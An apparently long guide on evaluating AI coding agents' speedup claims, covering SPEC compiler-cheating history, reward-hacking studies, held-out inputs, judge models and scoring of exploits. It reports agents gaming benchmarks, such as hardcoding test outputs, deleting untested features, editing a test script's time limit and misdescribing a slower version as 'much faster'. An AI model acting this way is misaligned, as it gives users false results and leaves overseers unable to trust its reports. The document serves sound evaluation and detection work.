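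A second program, eqntott, is a more suspicious case. It converts logical equations into truth tables, and spent about four fifths of its time in one small function that compared lists of 16-bit numbers. Some compilers began loading several of these numbers at once. Weicker (1995), in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence*, considered this legitimate if done properly, though it helped eqntott more than most programs. Mashey (1995), one of SPEC's founders, was more critical in *gcc as benchmark?*. Mashey had no objection to a general method that also sped up eqntott, but thought compilers were recognising the function's few lines and raising the overall integer score by 20 per cent.

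Intel (1996) announced in January that a bug in a test version of its compiler had overstated some of its integer scores by about 10 per cent. In the same online discussion as Mashey, Cliff Click traced the bug to the eqntott benchmark. The faulty code could leave a loop too early and still get the right answer on SPEC's data.

Mashey ranked ways of tuning for a benchmark from sensible to dishonest. Using a benchmark to find general weaknesses in a compiler is good practice. Adding an optimisation that helps almost nothing else is dubious. One Fortran compiler went further and searched the source code for "DONGARRA", because Jack Dongarra wrote the Linpack benchmark. When it found the name, it produced perfect code for that program. The worst cases are compilers whose benchmark-specific optimisations produce wrong code for other programs. One produced code that crashed unless text was aligned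 in memory, as it was in the benchmark.

### What SPEC's rule settles

SPEC (2020) treats a published CPU 2017 result as a claim that the methods behind it "improve performance for a class of programs larger than the SPEC CPU 2017 suites". The methods must also produce correct code for a larger class of programs, and compiler settings may not refer to the names of a benchmark's files, variables or subroutines. For the main "base" score, all the programs in a suite must use the same set of optimisations. The IBM workstation's improved compiler had used special settings for matrix300 and one other program.

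SPEC's rules clearly exclude a compiler that looks for a benchmark by name. They don't specify how many other programs an optimisation must speed up, or by how much. SPEC accepts that it is sometimes hard to tell whether an optimisation is legitimate.

In 2024, SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results for computers with Intel processors. One was a server result that SPEC (2023) had published for the manufacturer xFusion. In a note attached to that result, SPEC ruled that Intel's compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up xalancbmk, a program that converts XML documents into other formats. SPEC considered the optimisation too narrow and said it would publish no more results that used it, but left the old ones in its database for historical reference.

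Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* describes the optimisation as essentially cheating. SPEC's note doesn't use that word, and it doesn't describe the transformation, so outsiders will find it hard to judge how narrow it was.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares one of the marked results with a later one from a faster processor and a newer compiler that no longer had the optimisation. The newer machine scored higher on nine of the ten programs but markedly lower on xalancbmk. ServeTheHome puts the effect on the overall score at less than 10 per cent. Because that score is a geometric mean of ten programs, one program alone must run about 1.63 times as fast to raise it by 5 per cent.

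SPEC's rules for CPU 2026 are more exact. They now ban "benchmark specials", meaning methods tuned so narrowly to SPEC's programs that they wouldn't reasonably apply to independently written ones. A method counts as one if it recognises the benchmark by name or location, if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark's code or data, or if the method depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. A compiler maker can clear a method by showing that it speeds up part of at least one independent, real-world program by more than 1.75 per cent, based on the median of ten runs.

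If a method meets both tests or neither, SPEC has to judge. It considers, for example, whether the method's conditions are too specific to occur in a real program and whether a community-run compiler has adopted it. The rule settles the clearest cases, and compiler makers know what evidence to bring, but reasonable reviewers could still disagree about what counts as "too specific".

The rule also doesn't ensure that a score is representative. A method that speeds up a benchmark by 60 per cent and one other program by 2 per cent could still pass the second test. Cache blocking would pass easily, since many programs multiply matrices, yet it made matrix300 useless as a benchmark, so SPEC replaced it.

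An AI agent usually rewrites one program, so it makes more sense to require that its changes speed up that program on other inputs than that they speed up other programs. Weicker suggests testing a compiler by writing a program almost identical to the benchmark and checking whether the compiler treats it similarly. This method carries over well to an agent's code, where the evaluator can change one feature of a test input and check whether the speedup remains.

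### Agents scored on work they couldn't see

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 paper from the company Weco AI, applies this idea on a larger scale. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints it in full as an earlier version of the same work. Agents using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 43 tasks from KernelBench and ten from ALE-Bench, which scores programs on how well they solve problems such as scheduling and packing. Each run went through the usual loop of edits for 100 steps, using a public score but no private scores to guide the search.

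For KernelBench, the public score was the speedup of the kernel on its own, and the private score was the speed at which a complete model trained with the new kernel in place. For ALE-Bench, the public score came from a small set of examples and the private score from the full set. Zhao and colleagues counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private score didn't, or if a kernel failed in the private test.

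By this measure, 73.8 per cent of the KernelBench results and 46.8 per cent of the ALE-Bench results were reward hacking. On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain, which the abstract calls the percentage of reward hacking, grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents find most of the real gains early and that later steps increasingly favour changes that help only the public score.

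That may be right, but the numbers could also grow because agents given more steps improve the public score on more tasks, including tasks where a private gain was never likely. A task can count as reward hacking only once the agent has improved its public score. The growth therefore doesn't show that agents replaced real improvements with false ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tried self-critique, in which the model periodically checked its past edits and scores for signs that it was exploiting the benchmark. If it flagged an exploit, later prompts included the warning. The table shows the share of results they counted as reward hacking, averaged over the three models.

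| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| At random, with a 10% chance after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| At random, with a 15% chance | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| At random, with a 20% chance | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Self-critique clearly helped only on KernelBench, and only with two of the four schedules. It's hard to see why a 15 per cent chance of review should help when 10 and 20 per cent don't, so luck may have played a part. The ALE-Bench figures are even less certain because each comes from at most 90 runs on ten problems. Reviewing the work after each new best score did well on KernelBench but badly on ALE-Bench, so an evaluator can't rely on it. The reviews also didn't change the public score, which the agent still had to raise to succeed.

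More optimisation doesn't always make the problem worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrote the software around an AI research agent and kept versions that scored well on other tasks. On a subset of KernelBench, the agent's reward-hacking rate fell from 55 per cent for the first version to 39 and then 32 per cent for later ones. A version designed by people had a rate of 39 per cent. The paper doesn't identify which rewrites caused the fall. This result doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' result, because their agents were improving a single piece of code, while this system was improving the agent.

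### Whether every gap is reward hacking

A private score can fail to rise for reasons other than reward hacking. On KernelBench, the kernel may be only a small part of the training run. If it takes 2 per cent of the time, making it 1.5 times as fast gives the whole run a speedup of only 1.007×, which timing noise could easily turn into 0.99×. The study would then record reward hacking, even though the kernel is correct and faster.

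A kernel might also work well on its own but fail in training because it produces outputs but doesn't support the backward pass. Whether that is an exploit depends on whether the instructions said the kernel was for training. In the study's terms, an agent that turned off the backward pass to save time would get the same label as one that didn't know it was needed.

Zhao and colleagues equate reward hacking on ALE-Bench with overfitting, which means fitting the public examples too closely. Suppose an agent tries 100 settings for a packing program on five public examples and keeps the best. Some of that setting's advantage is luck, so it will usually do less well on new examples. An engineer who tuned the program by hand would have the same problem, and it can occur even when nothing in the code refers to the test.

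Under CAISI's standard, a score's validity doesn't depend on the agent's intent, so the evaluator can fairly withhold credit for the gain on the public examples. But the remedy depends on the cause. More varied public examples reduce overfitting, while an exploit requires repairing the harness or rejecting the code. A real gain in a small part of a program only needs a more modest description.

*SpecBench*, a later benchmark in which agents build whole programs such as compilers and databases, shows how much the label "reward hacking" can cover. Visible tests check each feature separately and hidden tests combine them. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test programs in a table of stored answers, which few people would object to calling reward hacking.

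They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without using SpecBench. It passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point difference arose because the compiler accepted invalid programs, a fault that its developers' own test suite had never checked for. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, but it looks more like an ordinary gap in testing. They also found larger differences for weaker models, as one would expect if many of the failures came from a lack of skill. A weak model may manage each feature alone but fail to make them work together.

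"Held-out gap" is a better name than "reward hacking" for the difference in speedup between benchmark inputs and held-out inputs, because measuring the difference doesn't show its cause. An evaluator can call it reward hacking after finding that the code relies on an exploit, such as stored test answers.

### The held-out comparison

The evaluator should choose the held-out inputs before the run, from records of real use if there are any. They must lie within the range that the contract permits. New random numbers of the same size and kind are not enough, because a kernel that is fast for only one size will do just as well on them. The procedure is then as follows:

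1. **Vary the size.** Include smaller and larger inputs, and sizes that don't divide evenly into blocks. Mashey recommends running code across a range of sizes, because a test at a single size shows only what happens when the data fits in the cache or when it doesn't.
2. **Vary the shape.** A matrix of 256 by 65,536 has exactly as many numbers as one of 4,096 by 4,096, but a kernel may process it much more slowly.
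3. **Vary the distribution.** Some programs take different amounts of time for different values. A sorting routine, for example, may be fast on data that is nearly in order and slow on data that isn't. Try sorted, repeated, mostly zero and very uneven values.
4. **Time both versions on every input.** Use the same number of rounds as for the public inputs, and calculate the geometric mean separately for the public and held-out sets.
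5. **Report both speedups.** For a claim about general use, put the held-out one first.

Changing one feature at a time makes the cause easier to find. Suppose an agent has sped up a kernel that processes one matrix at a time, and the evaluator gets these results:

| Input | Speedup |
|---|---|
| 4,096 × 4,096, public numbers | 3.0× |
| 4,096 × 4,096, new numbers | 3.0× |
| 4,095 × 4,095 | 1.0× |
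| 2,048 × 2,048 | 1.1× |
| 256 × 65,536 | 1.2× |

The speedup is the same when the input contains new numbers, so the kernel hasn't stored the public answers. But removing one row and one column from the input eliminates the whole gain. The geometric mean speedup for the three other sizes and shapes is 1.1×, which saves about 9 per cent of the running time, compared with 67 per cent on the public size.

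If the contract was for a general kernel, the accurate claim is a 1.1× speedup on held-out inputs, with a note that one size runs three times as fast. If the contract specified that size in advance and the kernel is still correct for the others, 3.0× is a fair claim for that size. The measurements are the same in both cases, so the evaluator can't tell the cases apart by setting a maximum gap between the two speedups.

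A smaller speedup can also mean that the held-out inputs leave less room for improvement. On very small matrices, for example, fixed overhead may take up most of the running time regardless of the kernel. To check this, the evaluator can time a trusted version, such as one written by an expert, on both the public and held-out inputs. If its speedup is 2.8× on the public inputs and 2.7× on the held-out ones, the fall from 3.0× to 1.1× is specific to the agent's code. If the trusted version also falls to 1.1×, the held-out inputs are probably the reason.

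The held-out set stays useful only while the agent learns nothing from it. If the evaluator rejects a version because of its held-out speedup and asks for another, the agent has learned something about that set, even if it never sees the inputs. After several rounds it may have fitted those inputs too, so the final version needs to be tested on a fresh set. Weicker drew a similar lesson from eqntott and recommended changing benchmarks from time to time. A good held-out result also doesn't replace reading the code, since Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added little to what an AI reviewer could detect.

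## Reviewing the code and scoring the runs

A reviewer still needs to read code that passes the checks on timing, correctness and held-out inputs, because the program may have lost a feature that no test covers, or the agent may have copied its change from a newer release. The reviewer reads the changed code, then the record of how the agent produced it, and decides how to score the run.

### What to read

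The changed code comes first because it settles most cases. The reviewer works from a diff, which lists every line that the agent added or removed, and asks what work the program no longer does and whether the task contract allows that. Some changes deserve a slow reading:

- a condition that looks for a particular input, size or file name
- results that the program stores between calls
- a new function that replaces one in the library or the harness
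- an error handler that hides a failure and carries on
- deleted code, especially checks and features that the tests don't cover.

All of these also occur in legitimate code, so they are reasons to look closer and not grounds for a verdict.

The transcript of a run contains the agent's messages, its commands and their output. It can show things that leave no trace in the code, such as whether the agent read the test answers. Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually tried several general solutions before it wrote special cases for the tests, and that it often added a comment saying so. Anthropic suggests watching for such comments, for unexpected changes to test files, and for many rounds of editing and testing on one file. The last sign is weak evidence in optimisation, where legitimate work also takes many rounds. A reviewer with little time can start at the point where tests began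 to fail.

It helps to collect the evidence in one file. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, gives its AI judges a log of the files the agent read and wrote, its calls to the evaluator, the final code, the agent's write-up, and scores that the researchers recomputed. The recomputed scores matter because the write-up may be wrong.

### GSO's HackDetector

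GSO shows how this kind of review works on real software. Of its 102 tasks, 70 come from NumPy and pandas, two Python libraries for numerical work and data analysis. To build a task, Shetty and colleagues searched a project's history for an expert's patch (set of changes) that had made the code faster, then gave the agent the code from before that patch.

In November 2025, Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, added an automatic reviewer called HackDetector. It works in three steps:

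1. It builds a case file with the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the agent's patch, and a short rubric on what counts as improvement and what counts as gaming the benchmark.
2. It sends the file to GPT-5 several times. Each time, GPT-5 returns a separate verdict with reasons.
3. It takes the majority verdict. The confidence is the share of verdicts on the winning side, so a vote of four to one gives 0.8.

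On average, HackDetector classified 30 per cent of a model's attempts as exploits. The correctness tests stopped some of these exploits, but those that passed still made up 18 per cent of all attempts. Most of those were too slow to affect the main score. When Shetty and Jain counted only patches that reached 95 per cent of the expert's speed, the rate of exploits fell to between 1 and 5 per cent. A benchmark that gave credit for any speedup would have rewarded many more exploits.

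Some of the exploits are clear. A Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a library for checking data, by deleting the code that registers new data types. Creating a type became almost instant, but programs could no longer save objects of some of those types, and no test covered this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a library that can fetch consecutive rows of a table about 100 times as fast as scattered ones. The expert's code checks that the whole list of requested rows is consecutive, but Claude's checks only the first, middle and last. If a user asks for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, Claude's version returns rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

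Shetty and Jain call another patch "classic reward gaming, not genuine optimization", but this verdict is easier to dispute. GPT-5 had to speed up NumPy's exponential function, and the tests included 16-bit numbers. Its patch calculated the answer for all 65,536 possible 16-bit values, stored them in a table, and sent every other kind of call to the original function. The table covers every 16-bit input, so unlike the table of three sums, it doesn't depend on which numbers the tests use. A better objection is that the patch replaced NumPy's function with an ordinary Python one, which lacks some of the original's features. If the contract requires those features, the patch fails. Otherwise it looks like a clumsy but legitimate specialisation.

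Voting has limits too, because repeated verdicts from one model on one file are not independent. If GPT-5's errors were independent and it were right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of five verdicts would be right about 94 per cent of the time. But if the model tends to misclassify lookup tables as cheating, it may do so in all five verdicts, and HackDetector will report a confidence of 1.

Shetty and Jain tuned HackDetector by checking hundreds of its detections by hand. This can reveal false positives but not exploits it missed. A judge tuned on a few cases may also do much worse on others. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge, built for a different task, that agreed with human labels 80 per cent of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning and 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54 repositories.

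### How often model judges are wrong

EvilGenie, a programming benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, allows a direct comparison between model judges and held-out tests. The judges received only the problem statement and the final program. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed none of the known exploits. On the nine problems with faulty tests, it wrongly flagged two programs and missed two exploits. But the comparison includes only 12 confirmed exploits, and people didn't read most of the unflagged programs, so the true number of misses could be higher.

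The held-out tests did less well. Across three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were exploits, three were partial solutions, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or overlooked an unusual input. Three of Claude's partial solutions passed every held-out test. EvilGenie's tests mainly checked answers, so these results don't count against timing the code on held-out inputs.

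GPT-5 missed two cases because it judged the code without seeing the tests. When an agent wrote a wrong answer to match a wrong test, the program looked like an ordinary mistake. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) similarly reports that models often dismissed degenerate code as poor engineering, even after the researchers gave them a more direct prompt. The models did better when they quoted specific lines and compared the code with a possible legitimate solution. An evaluator can ask for both in the rubric.

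Longer tasks seem to be harder to judge. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's figures for GPT-5, in which 2.3 per cent of runs were exploits, and the detection method missed 16.7 per cent of exploits and wrongly flagged 4.6 per cent of clean runs. At those rates, 1,000 runs would include 23 exploits, and the method would catch about 19 of them. It would also flag about 45 of the 977 clean runs, so about seven in ten flags would be wrong.

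For this reason, a person needs to confirm the flags, as CAISI does. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three reviewer models read the whole transcript, along with a rubric, the original score and the intended solution. The rubric gives examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. Each model gives its confidence from 1 to 10 and lists the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person can go straight to them. CAISI's published figures use an average confidence of 5 or more as the threshold, and people validated every case of successful cheating it reported.

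CAISI's method is slower than HackDetector's, but reading the transcript can reveal a copied solution that the patch alone may not. Using different models also helps because they may make different mistakes, and CAISI used their disagreements to find unclear rules in the rubric. Clearer instructions to the agents being tested also reduced false accusations, presumably by making it clear to the reviewers what was allowed.

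Checking only the runs that a model has flagged won't catch the exploits it missed. A person should also read the code behind the largest speedups and a random sample of the rest, whether or not the model flagged them.

The evaluator should hide the verdicts from the agent until it has finished working, because otherwise it could learn to exploit the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes one system in which an optimiser wrapped every explanation in stock phrases full of keywords the judge favoured, which raised the score without adding any content. Code comments could have the same effect, so it is worth asking for a second verdict with the comments removed.

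### Condemning a legitimate optimisation

Missing an exploit leaves a false speedup in the results, while wrongly calling a real speedup an exploit removes it and can damage the reputation of whoever built the system. Unfamiliar optimisations are most likely to be misjudged this way because they often skip work that the reviewer expected to see.

The best-documented false accusations come from KernelBench-Verified. Zhang and colleagues took 453 kernels that had passed their stricter tests and still ran faster than PyTorch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 then judged each one separately.

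| Flagged by | Kernels | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 6 | Four exploits and two legitimate optimisations |
| GPT-5.5 only | 34 | Mostly differences in how the kernels handle undefined values and other edge cases |
| Claude only | 8 | Incorrect algebra whose results stayed within the tolerance |
| Neither | 405 | Treated as legitimate |

One of the two legitimate kernels was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. It processed a network with 64 channels, and its main loop always stopped at 64. A fixed loop length lets the compiler write out all the steps in advance and keep intermediate values in the GPU's fastest storage. Both judges objected that the kernel would ignore any channels beyond the 64th, which is true, but the task specified 64. The other legitimate kernel had a loop fixed at 128 for a similar reason.

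The judges' instructions caused this mistake. They told each model to consider whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs, not just the shapes in the test, which is a stricter standard than the benchmark's. Asking a second model didn't help because it had the same instructions. Requiring both models to agree also let through the eight kernels with incorrect algebra, so agreement is a poor substitute for checking each accusation.

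At least one of the four remaining "exploits" is arguable too. The task was to calculate a cumulative product, in which each output is the product of all the numbers so far. The test multiplied 32,768 random numbers between 0 and 1, so within about 150 steps the product became too small to represent and was rounded to 0. GPT-5.5's kernel filled the output with zeros in advance and stopped multiplying once the product reached 0. It ran 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

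Claude based its verdict on the mistaken claim that the kernel would give wrong answers if the product never reached 0. In that case, the loop would simply continue. GPT-5.5 made a better objection, that an infinite or undefined value after the zero should change the result. But if the contract allows only finite numbers, multiplying in order gives 0 from that point on, so the kernel is right to stop. The accurate criticism is that the 4.3× speedup depends on the data. It applies only to products that quickly reach zero, and would probably disappear for numbers close to 1.

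An expert's patch can mislead reviewers in the same way if they treat it as the only acceptable answer. In one GSO task, the starting code decompressed whole frames of an image file. The expert added a simple check, while OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote the code to read only the essential information about each frame. Shetty and colleagues considered the agent's solution fundamentally better. A reviewer who saw only that the new code no longer decompressed the frames might have called it cheating.

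### Appealing a verdict

Either side should be able to challenge a verdict, and somebody other than the first reviewer should hear the appeal. The kernel with the fixed loop shows how this could work:

1. **State the charge.** Here it is that the kernel fails for more than 64 channels, and the reply is that the contract permits only 64. If both sides accept that reading, the appeal can end here.
2. **Isolate the change.** Apply only the disputed edit to the starting code and measure the result. Then remove only that edit from the agent's version. This shows how much of the speedup depends on it, and sometimes reveals that the gain came from something else.
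3. **Explain why it is faster.** The explanation should say what work the new code avoids and make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. If the fixed loop causes the gain, replacing the number 64 with a variable should remove much of it, while changing the values in the input should make little difference.
4. **Run it elsewhere.** Another person builds both versions from clean copies and times them with a different harness, and preferably on a second machine. A different type of GPU may give a different speedup for good reasons, but the gain should not vanish on the same type.

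The agent can supply the explanation, but the evaluator should test what the explanation predicts as well as judge whether it sounds plausible. If the developer can't explain a gain, that is a reason for caution, but not for rejecting the appeal when the code is correct and the speedup holds on new inputs with an independent harness.

Outsiders can appeal only if they can see the evidence. Shetty and colleagues released GSO's evaluation logs and transcripts in December 2025, seven weeks after they announced HackDetector. If an appeal doesn't settle the matter, the evaluator can mark the run as disputed and report the score with and without it.

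### Runs that contain both

Some runs contain both good work and an exploit. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to speed up a C++ program that trains a neural network. It rearranged the matrix multiplication to make better use of the cache and spread the work over several cores. With every test passing, it reached a 7× speedup, compared with the human standard of 4× for the task.

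The model made further changes, which produced wrong gradients (the numbers that training uses to adjust the network). It then added code that recognised the size of the test input and wrote the expected values into the results, instead of returning to the version that worked. The tests passed again and the model described the final version as "much faster", but it took about 82.5 seconds per iteration, compared with about 20 for the original. If the two timings are comparable, the final version took about four times as long as the original and almost 30 times as long as the model's best version.

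Calling this run an exploit is correct but leaves out the valid speedup it reached earlier. The evaluator has to decide which version counts, ideally in the contract. If only the final version counts, the run fails, which is fair for an agent that will work without supervision. If the best valid version counts, the run scores 7×, as long as the evaluator finds that version and times it again. Someone who just wants the faster program should recover the earlier version, so the harness should save every version that passes.

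Scoring is harder when one version of the code contains both a legitimate optimisation and an exploit. Suppose a program takes 12 seconds, a better algorithm reduces this to 6, and an exploit hides all but half a second from the timer. The reported speedup is 24×. If the reviewer can remove the exploit and the program still works, the legitimate speedup is 2×. If the program needs the exploit to pass, it has no valid speedup.

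In EvilGenie, Gemini edited the test script and removed its time limit, but its final program was correct under the original script. Gabor and colleagues class this as reward hacking. For a speed test, it makes sense to time the program with the original script, accept the result if it is valid, and record the edit separately.

### Three ways to score an exploit

After the review, the evaluator can count exploits as failures, discard them, or count them as successes. Suppose an agent makes ten runs. Six produce legitimate optimisations with a speedup of 2× over the starting code, two produce exploits with a measured speedup of 50×, and two produce no gain (1×).

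If exploits count as failures, each gets a speedup of 1, because the user would throw the new code away and keep the old. (A score of 0 would make the whole geometric mean 0.) The three results are:

$$\text{failures: } \sqrt[10]{2^6 \times 1^4} \approx 1.52$$

$$\text{discarded: } \sqrt[8]{2^6 \times 1^2} \approx 1.68$$

$$\text{successes: } \sqrt[10]{2^6 \times 50^2 \times 1^2} \approx 3.31$$

The runs are the same each time, but the average gain more than doubles between the first line and the last. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol vary far more. Besides the two mentioned earlier, METR published one that leaves out the cheating attempts:

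| Cheating attempts | Ten-run example | Length of task GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 1.52× | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 1.68× | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | 3.31× | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is far beyond the range where its tasks give reliable results.

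**Counting exploits as failures** is METR's standard method. The score then reflects what the user receives, since an exploit gives them no usable speedup, and an agent can't gain from cheating. But this method can underestimate ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might also have completed the task without it. In Cursor's test of Claude Opus 4.8, counting the looked-up fixes as failures would have cut the score from 87.1 per cent to about 32 per cent, yet the model scored 73.0 per cent when Cursor restricted its access to the fixes.

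**Discarding exploits** would have given about 71 per cent in the Cursor test, close to the restricted score. Discarding them works if the agent cheats about as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. Anthropic left flagged runs of Claude Mythos Preview out of its scores. CAISI suggests that evaluators may be able to discard violations when they are rare, but should consider automatically marking them as failures when they are common.

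Agents may cheat mostly on the hardest tasks, so discarding those runs can inflate their scores. Suppose an agent gets 2× on five easy tasks and no gain on five hard ones, for a geometric mean of 1.41×. If it cheats on all five hard tasks and the evaluator discards those runs, its mean rises to 2×. METR had a related problem when it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts. This left no data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval. If a faulty task caused the exploit, it is better to repair the task and rerun every agent on it.

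**Counting exploits as successes** is a reasonable way to measure what a harness would report without code review. It allows comparison with older, unreviewed results and shows how much an agent could gain from the benchmark's weaknesses. It also gives an upper limit on the legitimate speedup if reviewers wrongly rejected some optimisations. But an evaluator who publishes only the 3.31× figure claims a speedup that no user would get.

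Most claims about faster code should lead with the figure that counts exploits as failures and give the other two beside it. Readers who disagree with the reviewers' verdicts can then use a different figure, and a wide gap between the figures shows that the result depends heavily on those verdicts. GSO does part of this by reporting a hack-adjusted score as well as the original one. The adjustment moved o3 from second place to sixth and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth.

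The evaluator should also publish the number of legitimate runs, exploits, runs without a gain and disputed runs. A single verdict can change the score substantially. If an appeal clears one of the two 50× runs in the example, the first figure rises from 1.52× to 2.24×. The median speedup is 2× under all three treatments, with or without the appeal, so it is also useful to report when a few very large speedups are in doubt.

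## Describing a legitimate gain: weak baselines, overlooked optimisations and new algorithms

A speedup can pass every check and still be misleading. An agent might make a program 24 times as fast by inventing an algorithm, or by turning on a compiler setting that someone had left off. To find out which, the evaluator has to look at the baseline, and then at each change that contributed to the gain.

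### Faster than what?

People commonly use one of four baselines:

| Baseline | What a speedup over it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The starting code as found | How much time its present users save | Any fault in the code adds to the gain |
| The same code after automatic compilation | Whether the agent did better than a free tool | The tool doesn't work on every program |
| A tuned library | Whether a competent user should switch | The library may handle cases that the new code doesn't |
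| An expert's patch | Whether the agent matched someone who had worked on the same problem | The expert may have stopped early |

The measured speedup of PyTorch code can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. By default, PyTorch runs in eager mode, which carries out each operation separately, but its compiler, torch.compile, can merge operations automatically. Agarwal and colleagues timed embedding lookups, which fetch rows from a large table, and found that the compiler cut the time from 0.182 to 0.044 milliseconds. A new kernel that took 0.04 milliseconds would be about 4.6 times as fast as eager mode but only 1.1 times as fast as the compiler's output.

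For their own results, Agarwal and colleagues compared each kernel with the fastest of three baselines: eager mode, freshly compiled code, and stored timings for compiled code. GPT-5.6's kernels were faster than the fastest baseline on 22 of 56 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.235× on those 22.

A weak baseline can also lead people to credit a speedup to the wrong cause. The programmer Simon Willison asked Claude to write a small database function in both C and Rust that turns text such as "$1,200" into a number. The Rust version was faster, but the difference came from Rust's routine for reading numbers, which is about twice as fast as C's, rather than from the language itself. When Willison asked for a better C routine, Claude wrote one using a known shortcut called Clinger's fast path, and the C version caught up.

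It seems best to report two speedups, one over the starting code and one over the best version a competent user could easily have obtained. People who run the old code care about the first, and anyone who wants to know what the agent added needs the second.

### How many kernels still beat PyTorch

KernelBench's usual baseline is PyTorch with full 32-bit arithmetic. Since 2020, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have also offered TF32, a mode that slightly rounds the inputs of a matrix multiplication and runs it much faster. Users can turn it on with one line of code. If a generated kernel uses TF32 and the baseline doesn't, the measured speedup includes the gain from a setting that was available to everyone.

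In KernelBench-Verified, published in July 2026, Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on for the baseline as well and required each kernel to pass hidden tests. Seven models each wrote five kernels per problem without feedback, and the fastest correct one counted. The geometric mean speedup for GPT-5.5, the best model, fell from 1.43× to 0.88×. No model reached 1× on any of the three levels. On level 2, where matrix multiplications take up much of the time, the new baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's mean from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests lowered it to 0.85×.

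Many kernels were still faster than PyTorch. Depending on the model, the best kernel beat the stricter baseline on 39.7 to 53.0 per cent of problems. A user can adopt those kernels and keep PyTorch for everything else. If an agent gets 2× on one task and 0.4× on another, its geometric mean is 0.89×. A user who rejects the slow kernel gets 2× and 1×, which raises the mean to 1.41×. A model with an average below 1 is therefore unreliable at writing fast kernels, but some of its kernels can still be useful.

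The stricter baseline is still lenient because it uses eager mode. Zhang and colleagues accept that torch.compile would have been harder to beat on levels 2 and 3. On the other hand, a model that can test and revise its kernels would probably do better than one that can't. The TF32 baseline would also be unfair to a kernel whose task contract required full 32-bit arithmetic. When the researchers ran both sides in a 16-bit format, GPT-5.5's mean on level 2 rose to 1.63×, so a speedup on this benchmark means little unless the report also gives the baseline's number format.

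### Dividing a speedup into factors

Once the baseline is clear, the evaluator can work out how much each change contributed. Suppose a program takes 24 seconds and the agent's version takes 1. A reviewer applies the agent's changes one at a time and gets these results:

| Version | Time | Factor | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 24 s | | |
| With a defect repaired | 4 s | 6× | 56% |
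| With a known technique added | 2 s | 2× | 22% |
| With a new method added | 1 s | 2× | 22% |

The factors multiply to 24. To turn them into shares that add up to 100 per cent, the reviewer takes logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 6}{\ln 24} \approx 0.56 \qquad \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 24} \approx 0.22$$

On a logarithmic scale, both 2× steps get the same share, although one saved two seconds and the other saved one. The repair saved 20 of the 23 seconds, or 87 per cent. Seconds are the better measure for someone who pays the computing bill, but logarithms are better for comparing the changes as engineering, because an early change has more seconds available to save.

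The reported speedup depends on the baseline. The same one-second program is 24 times as fast as the code the agent received, four times as fast as that code without its defect, and twice as fast as a version that a good programmer had already tuned. Only the twofold gain over the tuned version is evidence about the new method.

Sometimes existing figures are enough to put a rough limit on how much one factor contributed to a speedup. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes RustQC, which combines 15 quality-control tools for genetic data in a single program. On a large dataset, the separate tools took more than 15 and a half hours and RustQC took just under 15 minutes, making it about 63 times as fast. If each old tool spent all its time reading the same data, and each took equally long, reading the data once instead of 15 times would give a 15× speedup.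 Under those assumptions, at least another factor of four came from something else, such as a faster language or more processor cores.

The shares can also depend on the order of the changes. Take a program that spends 8 seconds in part A and 2 seconds in part B. One change cuts A to 1 second, and another cuts B to 1 second:

| Order | Factor for the change to A | Factor for the change to B | Total |
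|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 3.33× | 1.5× | 5× |
| B first | 4.5× | 1.11× | 5× |

Neither order is more correct. A fair compromise is the geometric mean of each change's two factors, which gives 3.87× for A and 1.29× for B, and these still multiply to 5.

In the worst case, two changes do the same job, as the compiler setting and the handwritten formula can for the integer sum. Whichever one the agent applies first then gets all the credit. The report should describe the two as alternatives, because any division of the credit would be arbitrary.

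### Four kinds of gain

The example used three labels for the changes. A fourth is useful, because many gains come from tuning or recombining techniques that people already know:

| Kind of gain | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
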